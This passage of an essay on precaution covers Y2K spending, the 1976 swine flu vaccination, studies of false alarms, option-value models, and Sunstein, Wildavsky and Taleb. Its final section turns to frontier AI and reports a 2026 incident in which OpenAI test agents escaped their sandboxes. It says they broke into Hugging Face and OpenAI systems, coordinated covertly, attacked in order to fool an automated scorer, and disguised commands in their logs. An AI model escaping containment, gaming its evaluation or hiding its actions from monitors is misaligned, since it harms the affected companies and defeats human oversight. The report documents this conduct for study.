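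The threat of lawsuits made the imbalance worse. Jurors could easily understand the bug and had little sympathy for companies that knowingly ignored even a small risk. Quiggin thinks this helps explain why the panic was mostly confined to English-speaking countries, whose legal systems rely more on such suits. The *Y2K Act* limited damages, but one of its defences required defendants to show a good-faith effort to anticipate and prevent failures. Air Force staff took this as a reason to document everything. One manager spent a week recertifying a system after a minor change because he could not guarantee zero chance of failure.

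Society therefore stood to gain more from scepticism than the sceptics themselves did. Quiggin suggests formally appointing someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once appointed a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints. He doubts this would have prevented the overspending but thinks it might have reduced it. The Air Force's technical managers could have done the job, since they dealt with software failures every day and knew which ones mattered, but their superiors would not accept any risk.

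Companies and governments that embraced this precaution often opposed precautions against environmental dangers, so *A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) describes Y2K as an unexpected use of the precautionary principle. Aidan Davison later gave Slate three explanations for the difference. Y2K had a fixed date, after which the problem would be over, and political systems handle such events better than problems that develop slowly. The computer industry was used to constant upgrades, so the repairs only sped up what it was already doing. And people saw the bug as a design error, not a moral issue. Nobody proposed giving up computers, whereas the debate about climate change raises questions about how people should live, eat and travel.

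Self-interest probably mattered at least as much. A bank that repaired its payment system protected its own customers and profits, whereas a power company that reduces its emissions pays the whole cost of a benefit spread across the world. Executives could approve Y2K repairs without accepting a general duty of precaution, and many of the same companies went on resisting environmental rules.

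## How often feared harms proved unreal

Recombinant DNA, GM crops, nanotechnology and Y2K are well known partly because the predicted disasters did not happen, so they can't show how often such alarms are false. Supporters of precaution have made the opposite selection. Every case in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) was a missed warning. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, that the editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions, but no suitable ones emerged.

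To estimate how often alarms are false, researchers would need to list warnings before knowing their outcomes, then follow up every one. Nobody has quite done this. Hansen and Tickner instead examined cases that critics of regulation had already called false alarms.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The chapter builds on a paper by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them in a few books.

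They accepted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if it met two conditions. An authority must have suspected a risk and taken compulsory measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence must also have shown, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. High confidence meant at least 67 per cent, on a scale borrowed from climate science. The researchers relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, and where expert panels disagreed they usually rejected the claim of a false alarm. The full list divides as follows:

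| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

Nitrites show why the researchers kept trade-offs separate. These preservatives prevent botulism, an often fatal food poisoning, but can form carcinogens in the body. American officials kept nitrites legal, but in 1978 they made producers use less and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within about a year nearly all bacon was free of measurable carcinogens of this type, and the protection against botulism remained.

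Apart from swine flu, the false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In 1977 American officials required a warning label on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism does not appear to operate in people. In 1968 they withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, but a World Health Organization review in 1981 found irradiated food safe. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a blight to destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

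Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are much rarer than missed warnings, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

### Swine flu in 1976

On 5 January 1976 training resumed at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and a respiratory illness soon spread through the crowded barracks. Most of the sick soldiers tested had that winter's ordinary influenza. But one soldier died on 4 February, and by 13 February laboratories had found a different virus in samples from him and four others. It was a swine influenza related to the virus that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919.

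*Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that investigators identified 13 patients with swine flu. None of the nine they interviewed had been near pigs. Blood tests suggested that up to about 230 recruits had caught the virus, so it could clearly pass between people. It seems to have disappeared from the base during February. Doctors who searched the surrounding area found 301 infections with the ordinary strain by 19 March, but never isolated the swine strain outside Fort Dix.

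Several theories made the outbreak look ominous. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested a regular cycle, and some scientists thought that deadly strains returned after 60 or 70 years. Few people under 50 had any immunity. A new strain had always led to a major epidemic, although scientists had good records of only three pandemics. Journalists compared the new virus to that of 1918, but Walter Dowdle, a virologist at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recalls in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that none of the government's vaccine advisers thought it was as dangerous.

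When the advisers met on 10 March, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not discuss these figures, according to *Sencer Decides* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). Nobody answered when Russell Alexander, a public health specialist from the University of Washington, asked what evidence would lead them to store the vaccine instead of giving it to everybody.

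David Sencer, the CDC's director, had already considered stockpiling the vaccine with his staff and rejected it. Vaccination takes two weeks to protect people, while influenza makes them ill within days, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready. Sencer gave the government two weeks to decide because vaccine makers grew the virus in fertilised hens' eggs, and farmers would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that time of year. But that deadline applied only to making the vaccine. As Neustadt and Fineberg point out in *Reflections*, the government could have ordered it in March and decided later whether to use it.

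On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. British researchers then infected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A test on monkeys also suggested a mild disease. Officials reconsidered the programme but continued it. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from injury claims. Their refusal delayed the start and made many people suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine.

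About 40 million people received the vaccine in roughly ten weeks. Doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The rate was one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one per million among everyone else. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed vaccination against swine flu. The disease did not reappear anywhere that winter. Federal and state agencies had spent about $124 million, and the federal government later paid another $83 million in compensation.

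The original decision looks better under the break-even test. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, a $135 million programme was worth its cost at any probability of a pandemic above 135 / (0.5 × 3,900), or about 7 per cent. For a pandemic like that of 1957, which cost $7 billion, the threshold was about 4 per cent. Both figures fall within the range of the advisers' private estimates, so the programme was defensible in March, though not obviously right.

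Stockpiling would have saved less money than one might expect, because the vaccine itself accounted for about $100 million of the budget. Its main advantage was that the vaccine would have injured nobody unless there was a pandemic. But the campaign reached only about a fifth of the population in ten weeks, which suggests that a stockpile might have reached most people too late. Officials in sceptical states, however, told Neustadt and Fineberg that a second outbreak would have made everyone work faster, and that they could then have planned and finished the job within two months.

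Sencer and the programme's manager, Donald Millar, were still defending immediate vaccination thirty years later, arguing in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. That is a good argument for ordering the vaccine, but a less persuasive one for starting to inject it in the autumn, when tests had suggested a mild disease and nobody had found a second outbreak.

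Swine flu is the clearest of the four false alarms because the epidemic never came and the precaution hurt people. But it does not fit the definition well, since the lack of an epidemic does not show that the danger was imaginary.

### What the review could not count

Four of the critics' 88 accusations, less than 5 per cent, passed a strict test. The share of all precautions that were unnecessary may be different. Critics presumably chose the alarms they found most foolish, so the share among all regulations could be lower. But their books leave out any harmless product that a company abandoned before anyone heard of it, so they may miss some unnecessary precautions.

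The result also depends heavily on the undecided cases. Of the 32 cases that the researchers classed as either real risks or false alarms, 4 were false alarms, or one in eight. If all 32 undecided risks turned out to be unreal, false alarms could rise to 36 of the 88 cases, or 41 per cent.

Many of those cases may stay undecided, because it is very hard to show that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. A ban can make the problem worse, since companies have little reason to pay for studies of a product they can no longer sell.

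The category of real risks is also very broad. The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had called risks real without showing actual or potential harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements. Even a well-established risk may be too small to justify an expensive rule, but such a rule would not count as a false alarm under their definition, because the risk exists.

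More seriously, the review leaves out harm that unfounded fears cause without leading to regulation. In 1998 a small British study suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies later found no link. Frightened parents left their children unvaccinated, but the review does not count the episode as a false alarm because health authorities recommended the vaccine throughout.

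Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They suggest that accusations of over-regulation are so common partly because some companies deliberately spread doubt about the dangers of their products. There is good evidence that companies have done this, but that does not show whether any particular accusation is wrong.

### Critics who count differently

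The sociologist Allan Mazur followed up 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971, taken from a list that another researcher, Edward Lawless, published in 1977. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42 per cent) were false. Lawless did not select for false alarms, so this sample is a better guide to how often public warnings are mistaken. But Mazur counted warnings whether or not a government acted on them, so the figure does not measure how often regulation was unnecessary.

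Mazur also found that valid warnings more often began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than with officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was valid. These patterns are rough because they come from only 31 cases, and a new warning may not fit them.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was much more dismissive of environmental alarms. According to a *New York Times* review of his book *But is it true?* (1995), he judged claims of imminent catastrophe, apart from ozone depletion, to be "mostly false, unproven, or negligible". Hansen and Tickner class several of the same alarms as real, including acid rain and global warming. Later evidence clearly supports them on global warming. The disagreement over acid rain is partly about which harms to count. An American government assessment in 1996 found damage to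 sensitive mountain forests but not to most others, and Wildavsky could call that damage negligible while Hansen and Tickner could still class it as real.

False alarms can also damage health indirectly. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, argue that regulations make people poorer, and that poorer people die younger. They would rather society learn from harms as they appear and use its wealth to recover. This can work if harm appears quickly and affects few people.

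Waiting for harm to appear before acting can fail badly, as it did with asbestos. Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999, about 70 years after doctors had learned that the dust damaged the lungs. Because the cancers take so long to appear, workers inhaled the fibres for years before anyone could count the deaths, and a ban could not save those whose cancers were already developing. Swine flu vaccination, by contrast, stopped within weeks of the first reports of injury. Scientists can worsen delays like the one over asbestos if they treat a study that finds no clear effect as proof of safety, a mistake that Grandjean describes in *Science for precautionary decision-making*. A small or short study may fail to detect the harm.

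### The four episodes under the same test

Hansen and Tickner's list does not include recombinant DNA, nanotechnology or Y2K. It includes GM organisms, and separately the effect of Bt maize on monarch butterflies, and classes both as undecided. Applying the two conditions to each fear separately, with the evidence now available, gives the following results:

| Fear | Compulsory measures | Later evidence | Classification |
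|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous bacteria from ordinary gene splicing in K-12 | NIH rules from 1976 | Decades of use without known harm | False alarm |
| Illness from eating approved GM crops | European approval rules and moratorium | No harm found in large reviews | False alarm |
| Resistant weeds and insects from GM crops | Some, such as refuges | Resistance appeared | Real risk |
| Grey goo | None | Nobody has built an assembler | Alarm without regulation |
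| Cancer from long, stiff nanotubes | Some workplace controls | Cancer in animals, none yet linked to nanotubes in people | Undecided for people |
| Y2K failures in critical systems | Mainly disclosure duties | Engineers found serious faults | Real risk |
| Y2K collapse of society | Mainly disclosure duties | Little disruption even in poorly prepared countries | Alarm without regulation |

This count includes the 1976 NIH rules on recombinant DNA research, because the NIH could stop the grant of anyone who broke them. It excludes the 1974 pause, which scientists imposed on themselves. The fears behind the rules proved unfounded only for the ordinary experiments that made up most of the work. Nobody has shown that it is harmless to splice toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs into bacteria.

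Whether the fear of GM food was a false alarm is more disputable. Hansen and Tickner wrote before the National Academies' 2016 review and the larger 2019 repeat of Séralini's rat study, so their caution was easier to defend then. One could still object that resistant weeds and escaped genes are real harms, and that critics who look only at food define the risk too narrowly. But Hansen and Tickner counted food irradiation as a false alarm for consumers while leaving open whether it endangered workers. By the same standard, the fear of eating GM crops would also count as a false alarm.

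The definition of a regulatory false alarm can leave out a lot of wasted spending, as Y2K shows. Companies paid for most of the repairs themselves, so even a pointless check on a sprinkler would not count. If only 1 per cent of the estimated $100 billion that Americans spent was wasted, the waste came to $1 billion, which is more than the swine flu programme and its compensation payments cost together, even after adjusting for inflation.

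## What separated justified from wasteful precaution

A response can be sensible even if the alarm proves false, as with the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, and a real danger can attract wasteful spending, as Y2K did. The table compares the main measure taken in each of the four episodes.

| | Gene splicing: pause and NIH rules | GM crops: European moratorium | Nanomaterials: voluntary reporting | Y2K: checks and repairs |
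|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared path to harm | Clear steps, several of them unmeasured | Clear for weeds and escaped genes, vague for food | Clear for long fibres, vague for most particles | Fully understood, but nobody knew which devices had the fault |
| Worst case | A new disease, perhaps impossible to recall | Genes that nobody can remove, or slow illness | Cancers decades after exposure | Failure of power or payments, mostly repairable |
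| Cost, and who bore it | Better laboratories and delayed research, borne by scientists and funders | Lost sales and lost crops, borne by seed companies, farmers and small developers | Very little, borne by a few volunteers | About $100 billion in the United States, borne mainly by computer owners |
| What people learned | How weak the bacteria were | Little about safety | Names and uses of some materials | Which systems mattered, often after the money had gone |
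| Ease of undoing it | Easy, and the NIH did so within a few years | Easy in law, slow in practice | Easy, but the missing exposure records are lost | Impossible once owners had paid |
| Aim | Two types of experiment, then graded rules | Every new GM crop | Every nanomaterial, but optional | Everything from payment systems to microwave ovens |

Four episodes can't establish general rules. If each of the six features is rated good or bad, there are 64 combinations, and these episodes cover at most four. The NIH rules combined graded strictness with research and frequent revision, so nobody can tell from that case alone which of these mattered most. Anyone who already thinks a measure was foolish will also easily find faults in its design. Criteria for good precaution therefore have to rest mainly on reasoning about costs and probabilities, with the episodes as a rough check.

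### Acting now or waiting to learn

The break-even test treats a decision as final, but officials can often postpone it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies such a decision, about development that would permanently change the environment and whose future costs were uncertain. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the argument as a simple two-period model.

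Suppose a company wants to release a fast-growing fish into a country's rivers, and nobody could ever remove it. The fish would earn $30 million in the first five years. After that it would be worth another $200 million if it is harmless, but would cost $500 million if it drives out native species. Biologists put the chance of this harm at 20 per cent, and a five-year study in closed ponds would settle the question.

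| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Expected value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 30 + 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 500 | 90 |
| Wait five years and do the study | 0.8 × 200 | 160 |
| Wait five years without a study, then release | 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 500 | 60 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

A government that compared only releasing the fish now with never releasing it would allow the release. Waiting for the study is worth $70 million more than releasing now, before subtracting the study's cost, because the government would then release the fish only if it is harmless. If nobody does the study, officials know no more after five years than at the start, so they make the same decision late and the country loses $30 million.

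The general rule is short. Let *B* be the benefit lost during the pause, *p* the probability of harm, and *L* the lasting loss if the harm occurs. Waiting for a conclusive study is better than going ahead if

*p* × *L* > *B*.

The $200 million is not in this rule because the country can still collect it after the pause. The break-even probability of harm is 30 / 500, or 6 per cent. If the only choice were between releasing the fish now and never releasing it, the break-even probability would be 230 / 700, or about 33 per cent. The chance to learn therefore justifies a temporary pause at a much lower probability of harm than a permanent ban would need.

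Real studies can miss a harmful fish. If this one would catch a harmful fish with probability *r* and always pass a harmless one, the pause is justified if *p* × *r* × *L* > *B*. This is the original break-even test, with the cost of delay as the cost of the measure. Here, the study needs more than a 30 per cent chance of catching a harmful fish. If *r* is zero, the pause is not justified, however large the loss.

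The result depends on irreversibility. If the government could recapture the fish and repair the damage for $50 million, releasing them now would be worth 30 + 160 − 0.2 × 50, or $180 million, which is more than waiting. Even a permanent change can be worth making immediately. If the fish earned $120 million in the first five years, releasing them now would also be worth $180 million. Arrow and Fisher accepted this. Fisher and Hanemann quote them as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then balances against the costs as usual.

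Economists call the value that the study adds to waiting, here $100 million, *quasi-option value*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that this value exists only if people learn something while they wait and are still free to act on it.

People can learn some things only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off California, where a company must drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. The prospect of learning then strengthens the case for some development, and the practical question is how little is enough to learn from. The NIH could test tumour-virus genes inside sealed laboratories while the wider restrictions stayed in force. Golden Rice is closer to the oil example, since nobody can measure its effect on village children unless some of them eat it. Europe did gain evidence about GM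 food while it waited, but largely because North Americans were eating it.

The same reasoning can favour delaying a precaution. The OECD notes that policy costs can also be irreversible, such as spending on equipment with only one use. Nobody could recover the money spent inspecting a sprinkler for Y2K faults, and the estimated failure rate of embedded chips fell by a factor of about 2,000 during 1999. Stockpiling the swine flu vaccine in 1976 would have kept open the choice of whether to use it, but the injuries from the injections were irreversible.

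### When harm builds up with exposure

The fish is an all-or-nothing choice. With dust or a pollutant, people can reduce their exposure later but can't erase what has already accumulated. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modelled a product that people consume in two periods, with scientists learning between the two how toxic it is. They asked whether people should consume less in the first period because they expect to know more in the second.

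Two effects pull in opposite directions. People who expect better information can plan to use the product more sensibly later, so they worry less about the future and consume more now. But they will also react strongly to the news, so their future exposure becomes more variable, which is a reason to be careful now. Without any irreversibility, the second effect wins only if

*P* > 2*A*.

*A* measures risk aversion, how much people dislike a gamble, and *P* measures prudence, how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. If *v* is the satisfaction people get from consuming an amount *c*, then *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. In a form of *v* that economists often use, *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so they do not establish whether the condition holds.

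In a numerical example, each unit of the product does damage worth either 1.15 or 0.8 units, with even odds, and 90 per cent of what people consume in the first period remains toxic in the second. A coming study will shift the odds to 70–30 one way or the other. With γ at 0.5, people who expect the study consume 4 units in the first period instead of 10. If they also cannot remove the accumulated stock faster than it decays, they consume less than 2. With γ at 2 and no such limit on removal, people consume more when they expect the study than when they don't.

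"We will know more soon" is therefore a weak argument by itself, whether for acting or for waiting. In a book chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to keep more flexibility when uncertainty grows has "a weak economic basis". The argument from irreversibility is stronger. Gollier and colleagues found that being unable to undo accumulated harm, considered alone, always favours caution, although other effects can outweigh it.

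### Six criteria and the cases that strain them

A precaution needs *a stated path to harm*. Long nanotubes resemble asbestos, which gave toxicologists something they could test on mice within a week, whereas nobody could test grey goo. The path can be incomplete. A review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* in the magazine America defends protecting people from pollutants before anyone fully understands how they do harm, and asbestos shows why that can be right. Y2K shows that a clear path is a reason to investigate but a poor guide to how often the harm will occur. Engineers could explain exactly how a two-digit year would cause an error, yet nearly all the embedded chips were fine.

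Precaution is most valuable against a loss too large or lasting to repair. This was the best argument for the 1974 pause. The GM golf-course grass that escaped in Oregon is a harder case, because so far it has been little more than a nuisance. A change can be permanent and still not matter much, so officials also have to judge how much harm it would do.

*The losses from a precaution, including those from delay, have to be in proportion to the danger.* Europe's ban on the food whitener E171 meets this criterion even if the additive is harmless, because consumers lose so little. Swine flu vaccination is harder to judge, because the side effects of a precaution can be as uncertain as the danger it addresses, and officials did not know the vaccine's full cost when they chose it. Adding the $83 million later paid in compensation raises the break-even probability for a pandemic like that of 1968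 from about 7 to about 11 per cent. The higher figure is still within the range of the advisers' private estimates, but it accounts for the injuries only through the compensation paid.

Good rules *produce evidence*. The NIH's experiments let it relax its containment rules with some confidence. Governments have usually spent much less on such research than on developing products. The European Environment Agency reports that over two decades the EU spent about 3 per cent of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying possible hazards. The US Department of Agriculture spent 1 per cent of its $1.8 billion biotechnology research budget on risk between 1992 and 2002. Access can also be a problem. Twenty-six American academics complained that they could not study GM seeds properly because companies owned them. Repairs to bank computers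 before 2000 fit this criterion poorly, because a repaired program can't show what the fault would have done. They were still justified, because the fault was plain from the code and leaving it in place to see what happened would have been too risky for the bank.

A rule also needs *a revision clause that officials actually use*. The NIH's frequent changes to its guidelines after 1978 support this criterion. But the power to reopen a decision can make useful technologies harder to introduce, as when Golden Rice lost its planting permit without new evidence of harm to consumers. Developers and farmers will invest less in a crop if they expect such reversals, so revisions should depend on the kinds of evidence that officials have specified in advance.

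Finally, people should *aim their effort at the few critical problems*. Readers of *The misallocation of scepticism*, a 2006 blog post by the economist John Quiggin, disagreed about how far this applied to Y2K. One who had worked for a Y2K auditing firm recalled seeing about 10,000 separate date errors in eight months, and said most would not have crashed a computer. Another objected to fixing systems only after they failed, because if many had failed at once, there might have been too few programmers to repair them quickly. This is a good point about large companies with connected systems, but a weaker one about sprinklers.

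The NIH's treatment of human DNA is a hard case for this last criterion. Its officials targeted their rules carefully and put some of their strictest controls on genes from humans and other primates, but later evidence gave little reason to single out most of those genes. Narrow rules save money only if somebody has correctly identified what is dangerous, which is a reason to start with an inventory and some tests. Marchant proposes a legal ban on discriminating against products because of how they were produced. Such a ban would have ruled out Europe's process-based law for GM crops, even in the early years when that law made sense.

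### Sunstein and the risks of precaution

All six criteria require officials to compare a precaution with the alternatives. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong precautionary principle makes that comparison impossible. He takes the principle to require regulation of any scientifically plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulation nearly always creates plausible risks of its own, so the principle forbids both action and inaction.

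One of Sunstein's examples is an American proposal to cut the permitted arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. It would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. The head of the EPA feared that the expense would close some water companies and drive their customers to private wells with even more arsenic. Some economists also estimate that there is one additional death for every $7.25 million or $15 million spent on regulation, because the expense makes people poorer and poorer people are less healthy. On those figures, the arsenic rule would have caused 13 to 28 deaths a year. Sunstein does not vouch for the estimates. They only have to be plausible for his argument to work, because the strong precautionary principle requires no more than plausibility for any other risk.

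Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they notice a new danger more readily than a lost benefit, believe nature is kind, and remember vivid disasters. Defenders of the principle can reply that officials are also biased against precaution, for example when they ignore harms that will appear after they leave office. Sunstein agrees that a push towards precaution sometimes helps for this reason. But the people who would gain from a new technology may be just as easy to neglect, and the children who might have eaten Golden Rice are a clear example.

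His argument does not refute the weaker versions of the principle. He calls the European Commission's procedure sensible and suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence: research for a weak suspicion, public disclosure for a stronger one, and controls only when the evidence is stronger still.

Sunstein later defended a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), which recommends precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people underrate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures that cost money now and help much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities.

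A common rule for that last situation is *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It helps when one option clearly has the worst outcome and avoiding it means giving up little. It helps much less with scenarios like grey goo, so anyone applying a catastrophe principle still has to explain how the harm could happen.

### Wildavsky and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who judged most environmental alarms mistaken, went further than Sunstein. In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, he contrasted anticipation, which means preventing dangers before they appear, with resilience, the ability to cope with them afterwards. He argued that nobody can predict most dangers, so money spent guarding against particular ones is often wasted, while wealth and general knowledge help against all of them. A society that forbids trials because they might go wrong also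 loses what it would have learned from them. For example, doctors learned about some blood groups only by giving transfusions.

The two-period model supports Wildavsky's case for resilience where errors are small, visible and repairable, and where people learn mainly by doing. Most Y2K faults in ordinary offices were like that. The model supports anticipation where the harm is slow or hidden, as with Britain's faulty Down's syndrome tests, since no amount of national wealth could restore the choices the women had lost. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it. The choice is harder when a danger is poorly understood but a mistake would be permanent, and resilience helps least in those cases.

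The two strategies can also work together. A list of a company's computer systems helps prevent failures and repair them, and a register of workers who handle nanotubes would help doctors whether or not the fibres prove dangerous.

### Taleb and the risk of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that some risks should not go into a cost-benefit calculation at all. They reserve the precautionary principle for risks of *ruin*, a loss from which a whole system can never recover, such as human extinction. For these risks, they would require near-certainty of safety, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

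Their first mathematical reason is that small risks of ruin accumulate if people keep taking them. A one-in-10,000 risk of ruin has about a 63 per cent chance of causing it if taken 10,000 times, and over 99 per cent if taken 50,000 times. Their second reason is that they treat the loss of the entire future as infinite. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

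They care most about whether harm can spread. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but its effects are mainly local, so they would let governments weigh the costs and benefits of nuclear power on a small scale. They also exempt vaccination. They apply the precautionary principle to GM crops because the plants reproduce, cross with wild relatives and enter much of the food supply. In 2014 almost 90 per cent of American maize and 94 per cent of soybeans were genetically modified. They argue that farmers who breed crops traditionally try changes locally and slowly, so bad ones die out before they spread. In their view, genetic engineers skip this long test, and planting vast fields of a single crop then multiplies any mistake.

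Taleb and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Golden Rice. They prefer established remedies such as adding vitamins to food, and liken citing famine in support of GM crops to urging people to escape poverty by playing Russian roulette. They also think Sunstein misses the difference between local harm and global ruin. They argue that nature need not be kind to be a useful guide, because its value comes from having survived an enormous number of small variations.

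The argument that risk accumulates depends on each exposure carrying a new, independent risk. But a particular Bt gene either can wreck the world's ecosystems or it can't, and every harvest without disaster is some evidence that it can't. If a crop's risk began at one in 10,000 and halved each year, the total over all future years would stay below two in 10,000. Taleb and colleagues reply that surviving a few rounds of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. That is true of new GM traits, because each one brings a new risk. It is a good reason to assess new traits one at a time, but a weaker reason to ban traits that farmers have grown for decades.

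Treating ruin as an infinite loss creates another difficulty when a ban also carries some chance of ruin. Suppose there is a tiny chance that a blight will destroy the world's main grain crops and that only genetic engineers could produce resistant plants in time. The expected loss is then infinite with or without a ban, so the calculation gives no answer, which is Sunstein's problem again. Taleb and colleagues argue that removing a source of danger is usually safer than adding a new intervention, and that some natural risks are small enough to treat as zero. But deciding which risks are small enough requires the kind of probability estimate that the argument was meant to avoid.

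Taleb and colleagues also never describe how a GM crop would cause ruin. Genes have escaped and weeds have become resistant to herbicides, but neither has come close to causing a global collapse. Large fields of identical plants are a real danger, but the potato famine they use as an illustration involved conventionally bred potatoes. Modern breeders can also create a variety with radiation and sell it widely within a few years, without centuries of local testing. Applied consistently, the argument would restrict much of conventional breeding.

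The distinction between local harm and harm that spreads is still useful because it helps officials decide where to put barriers. The barriers around the Oregon grass trial were inadequate, which is a good reason to grow wind-pollinated plants in greenhouses until ecologists have studied them, but not to ban every GM crop.

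## How far frontier AI resembles the earlier cases

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By 2026 companies often ran these models as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code. People fear that somebody will misuse a model to break into computers or design a disease, or that an agent will accidentally do damage while pursuing the task it was given. They also fear loss of human control, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody chose and people can no longer stop them. Predictions of human extinction rest mainly on loss of control.

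Milder versions of these harms have already occurred. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. METR, an American research group that tests AI models, has documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in which agents clearly acted against the intentions of their developers or users, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The most serious publicly known case happened in July 2026.

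### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated computers that serve the same purpose as the NIH's sealed laboratories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out of the sandboxes and reached the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack either company. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

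Each of the test's 898 tasks required an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have had no solution. The 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat on the test.

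Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them, and they attacked mainly to learn how to fool it. The scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

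Many agents joined in even though their written reasoning described the attack as unethical or outside their task. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the other agents. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some of their commands so that the record showed different ones. They did this to deceive the scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records.

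People at OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. One team noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May. In early July another team repaired a system that the agents had overloaded, and wiped an earlier message board without understanding what it was. The tests then resumed. OpenAI was not using its software for monitoring the models' reasoning and raising an alarm on these tests. The company later found that the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models.

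OpenAI's 37-page report and the investigators' 91-page report both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators looked mostly at one week and left out the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary cause, while the investigators think information about the scorer mattered more.

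### From cheating to takeover

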